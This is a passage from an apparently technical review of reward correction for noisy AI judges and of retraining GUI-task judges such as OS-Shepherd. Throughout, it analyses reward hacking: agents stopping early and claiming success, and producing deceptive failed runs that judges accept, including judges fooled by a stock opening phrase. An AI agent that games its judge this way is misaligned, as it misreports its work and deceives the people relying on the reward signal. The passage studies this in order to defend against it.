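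Cai and colleagues state that their formulas assume error rates don't vary with the content of an answer. They cite language model judges, including GPT-4o, that accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers when the answers opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. In such cases, they treat the correction as fixing the average error and derive a term for the remaining bias.

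Sumyk and Kosovan suggest estimating error rates separately for each application or type of task. This would make the estimates more accurate, but all runs on the same task would still get the same correction, so it would not affect the agent's choice between finishing a task and appearing to finish it. To affect that choice, the rates would have to differ between runs of the same task, for example between those that end with visible evidence of completion and those that end with only a claim. A team that could measure that difference could make better use of it by revising the judge's instructions.

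The judge's error rates also change as the agent does. In the example, the false positive rate rises to 90% once the obvious failures disappear, so a correction estimated before training would be badly out of date. A correction based on the new error rates would be even worse. R − F would now be −0.1, so an accepted run would earn −1 and a rejected run +9. Successes would again earn 1 on average and deceptive failures 0, but if the agent ever failed obviously, the judge would certainly reject the run and the agent would earn 9.

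Re-estimating the error rates regularly can handle milder drift. Cai and colleagues estimate false negatives during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second model. Suppose a checker accepts 20 of 100 answers, and the second model finds two correct answers in a sample of 20 rejected ones. That implies eight missed successes among the 80 rejected answers, so the false negative rate is 8 / (8 + 20), or about 29%. This assumes that all 20 accepted answers are correct, which is reasonable for a strict rule-based checker but not for a GUI judge. If half of the 20 were failures, the true rate would be 8 / (8 + 10), or about 44%. A GUI team would therefore have to check a sample of the accepted runs too.

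### When R − F is small

A judge that barely distinguishes successes from failures produces very large corrected rewards. The last column of the table shows roughly how many runs a team would need, relative to using a perfect judge, to estimate an agent's 10% success rate equally well.

| R | F | R − F | Reward if accepted | Reward if rejected | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.8 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 2.6 times |
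| 90% | 30% | 0.6 | 1.17 | −0.50 | 7 times |
| 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 68 times |
| 55% | 45% | 0.1 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 276 times |

Sumyk and Kosovan, like Cai and colleagues, warn that dividing by a small R − F increases the variance of the update. But the signal grows by the same factor, so the corrected reward is no noisier relative to the signal than the raw one. The practical danger is that, without normalisation, individual updates become several times larger and destabilise training.

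Errors in the estimated recall R and false positive rate F are mostly harmless, because they only slightly change how the reward is shifted and rescaled. The exception is an estimate of R − F with the wrong sign, which would train the agent to produce runs that the judge rejects. For example, if 30% of the 840 calibration runs succeed and the judge's true recall and false positive rate are 55% and 50%, there is about a 9% chance that the estimated difference is negative.

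To keep training stable, Sumyk and Kosovan suggest limiting the size of corrected rewards, moving uncertain estimates towards prior expectations, or abstaining when the judge has low confidence. The limits need to be wider than 0 to 1. Corrected rewards are at least 1 for accepted runs and at most 0 for rejected runs, so limiting them to that range would restore the raw verdicts.

### Retraining the judge

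Retraining can change which runs the judge accepts, so it might reduce errors that depend on the run. Sun and colleagues trained two judges, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, from open Qwen3.5 models of those sizes. In the first stage, they trained the models to imitate the written reasoning and verdicts of stronger judges on about 96,600 examples from the vote-filtered OS-Shepherd-100K. This corrected much of the original models' leniency, but the judges still had trouble with failed runs that looked successful. The team inspected these cases and concluded that most were hard to judge rather than wrongly labeled.

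The second stage targets those failures with reinforcement learning, using GRPO. Here the judge is the model in training, and its answers earn the rewards:

1. The team looked for runs on which the judge's default answer was wrong but some of its randomly sampled answers were right. It collected about 3,100 runs, mostly accepted failures, and included some ordinary successes to protect recall.
2. For each run, the judge wrote eight answers, each with its reasoning and a verdict.
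3. An answer earned 1 if its verdict matched the label, 0.1 if the verdict was wrong but in the required format, and 0 if the format was wrong.
4. The algorithm made the better answers in each group of eight more likely. A mild penalty kept the judge close to the model from the first stage, and the part of the model that processes images stayed fixed.

Choosing runs with mixed answers makes sense because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer earns the same reward. But it also leaves out the failures that the judge accepts every time, which an agent could exploit most reliably. The labels have a related weakness, because if all the voting judges accepted a failure, training would teach OS-Shepherd to accept it too.

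The short second stage, about 150 updates, raised validation accuracy from roughly 70% to 77%. The validation set had only about 200 runs, and the team kept the version that scored best on it, so the true gain may be smaller.

The table compares the finished judges with the original models on the human-labeled runs of *OSReward*. The last column is the precision that the full-set rates imply for an agent that succeeds in 10% of its runs.

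| Judge | R, full set | F, full set | R, hard set | F, hard set | Precision at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, original | 98.9% | 40.1% | 97.7% | 85.9% | 22% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 14.0% | 66.3% | 42.4% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 92.4% | 25.5% | 83.7% | 63.1% | 29% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.0% | 13.8% | 68.6% | 39.9% | 41% |

Both stages together cut the smaller judge's false positive rate by about two-thirds and the larger judge's by nearly half. Recall fell by 12 points for the smaller judge and 7 for the larger one. On the hard set of deceptive runs, the smaller judge's false positive rate halved, but its recall fell by 31 points. Recall minus false positive rate (R − F) rose for both judges on both sets, so the training did more than make them stricter.

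The improvement in overall accuracy came mainly from the first stage. Sun and colleagues say the second stage lowered the false positive rate but also recall, and left the judge's ability to tell successes from failures essentially unchanged. It therefore worked much like a stricter cut-off. This is unsurprising, because most of the runs used to train the judge in that stage were failures, and a judge can earn more reward on such a set by answering "failure" more often. They say the second stage changed the judge's behaviour most on the hard set.

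For an agent that succeeds in 10% of its runs, the noise model predicts that retraining the judge widens the advantage gap between successes and failures, from about 1.2 to 1.8 with the smaller judge and from 1.4 to 1.75 with the larger one. Once the agent succeeds in more than about 70% of its runs, the original judges would give slightly larger gaps because they reject fewer successes.

Retraining the judge reduces the danger from deceptive failures, as the earlier comparison between careful work and stopping early shows. If stopping early produces runs like those in the hard set, the original 9B model would accept careful runs more often than early-stopped ones only if the careful runs succeeded more than about 78% of the time. That threshold falls to about 39% for OS-Shepherd-9B, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.8. An agent whose success rate is below its judge's threshold could still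 get more reward by stopping early and claiming success.

OS-Shepherd's main advantage over the strongest commercial judges is its lower cost. Sun and colleagues estimate that judging a modest training run would cost about $68 with the 9B model, compared with about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. In their tests on three existing benchmarks, OS-Shepherd agreed with the scripted checkers more often than any other open judge did, including one about 44 times the size of the 9B model. These tests used the finished judges, so they don't show whether the second stage contributed.

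Sun and colleagues didn't train an agent on OS-Shepherd's verdicts. The closest evidence is the *SEAgent* experiment, but it compared a fine-tuned judge with one whose verdicts were almost uninformative. The original Qwen3.5 models already tell successes from failures fairly well, so retraining them would probably help an agent less. An agent trained on OS-Shepherd's verdicts might also learn to produce failures that the judge still accepts. The team could then retrain the judge on the agent's new runs, but someone would have to label the failures that the strong judges also miss.
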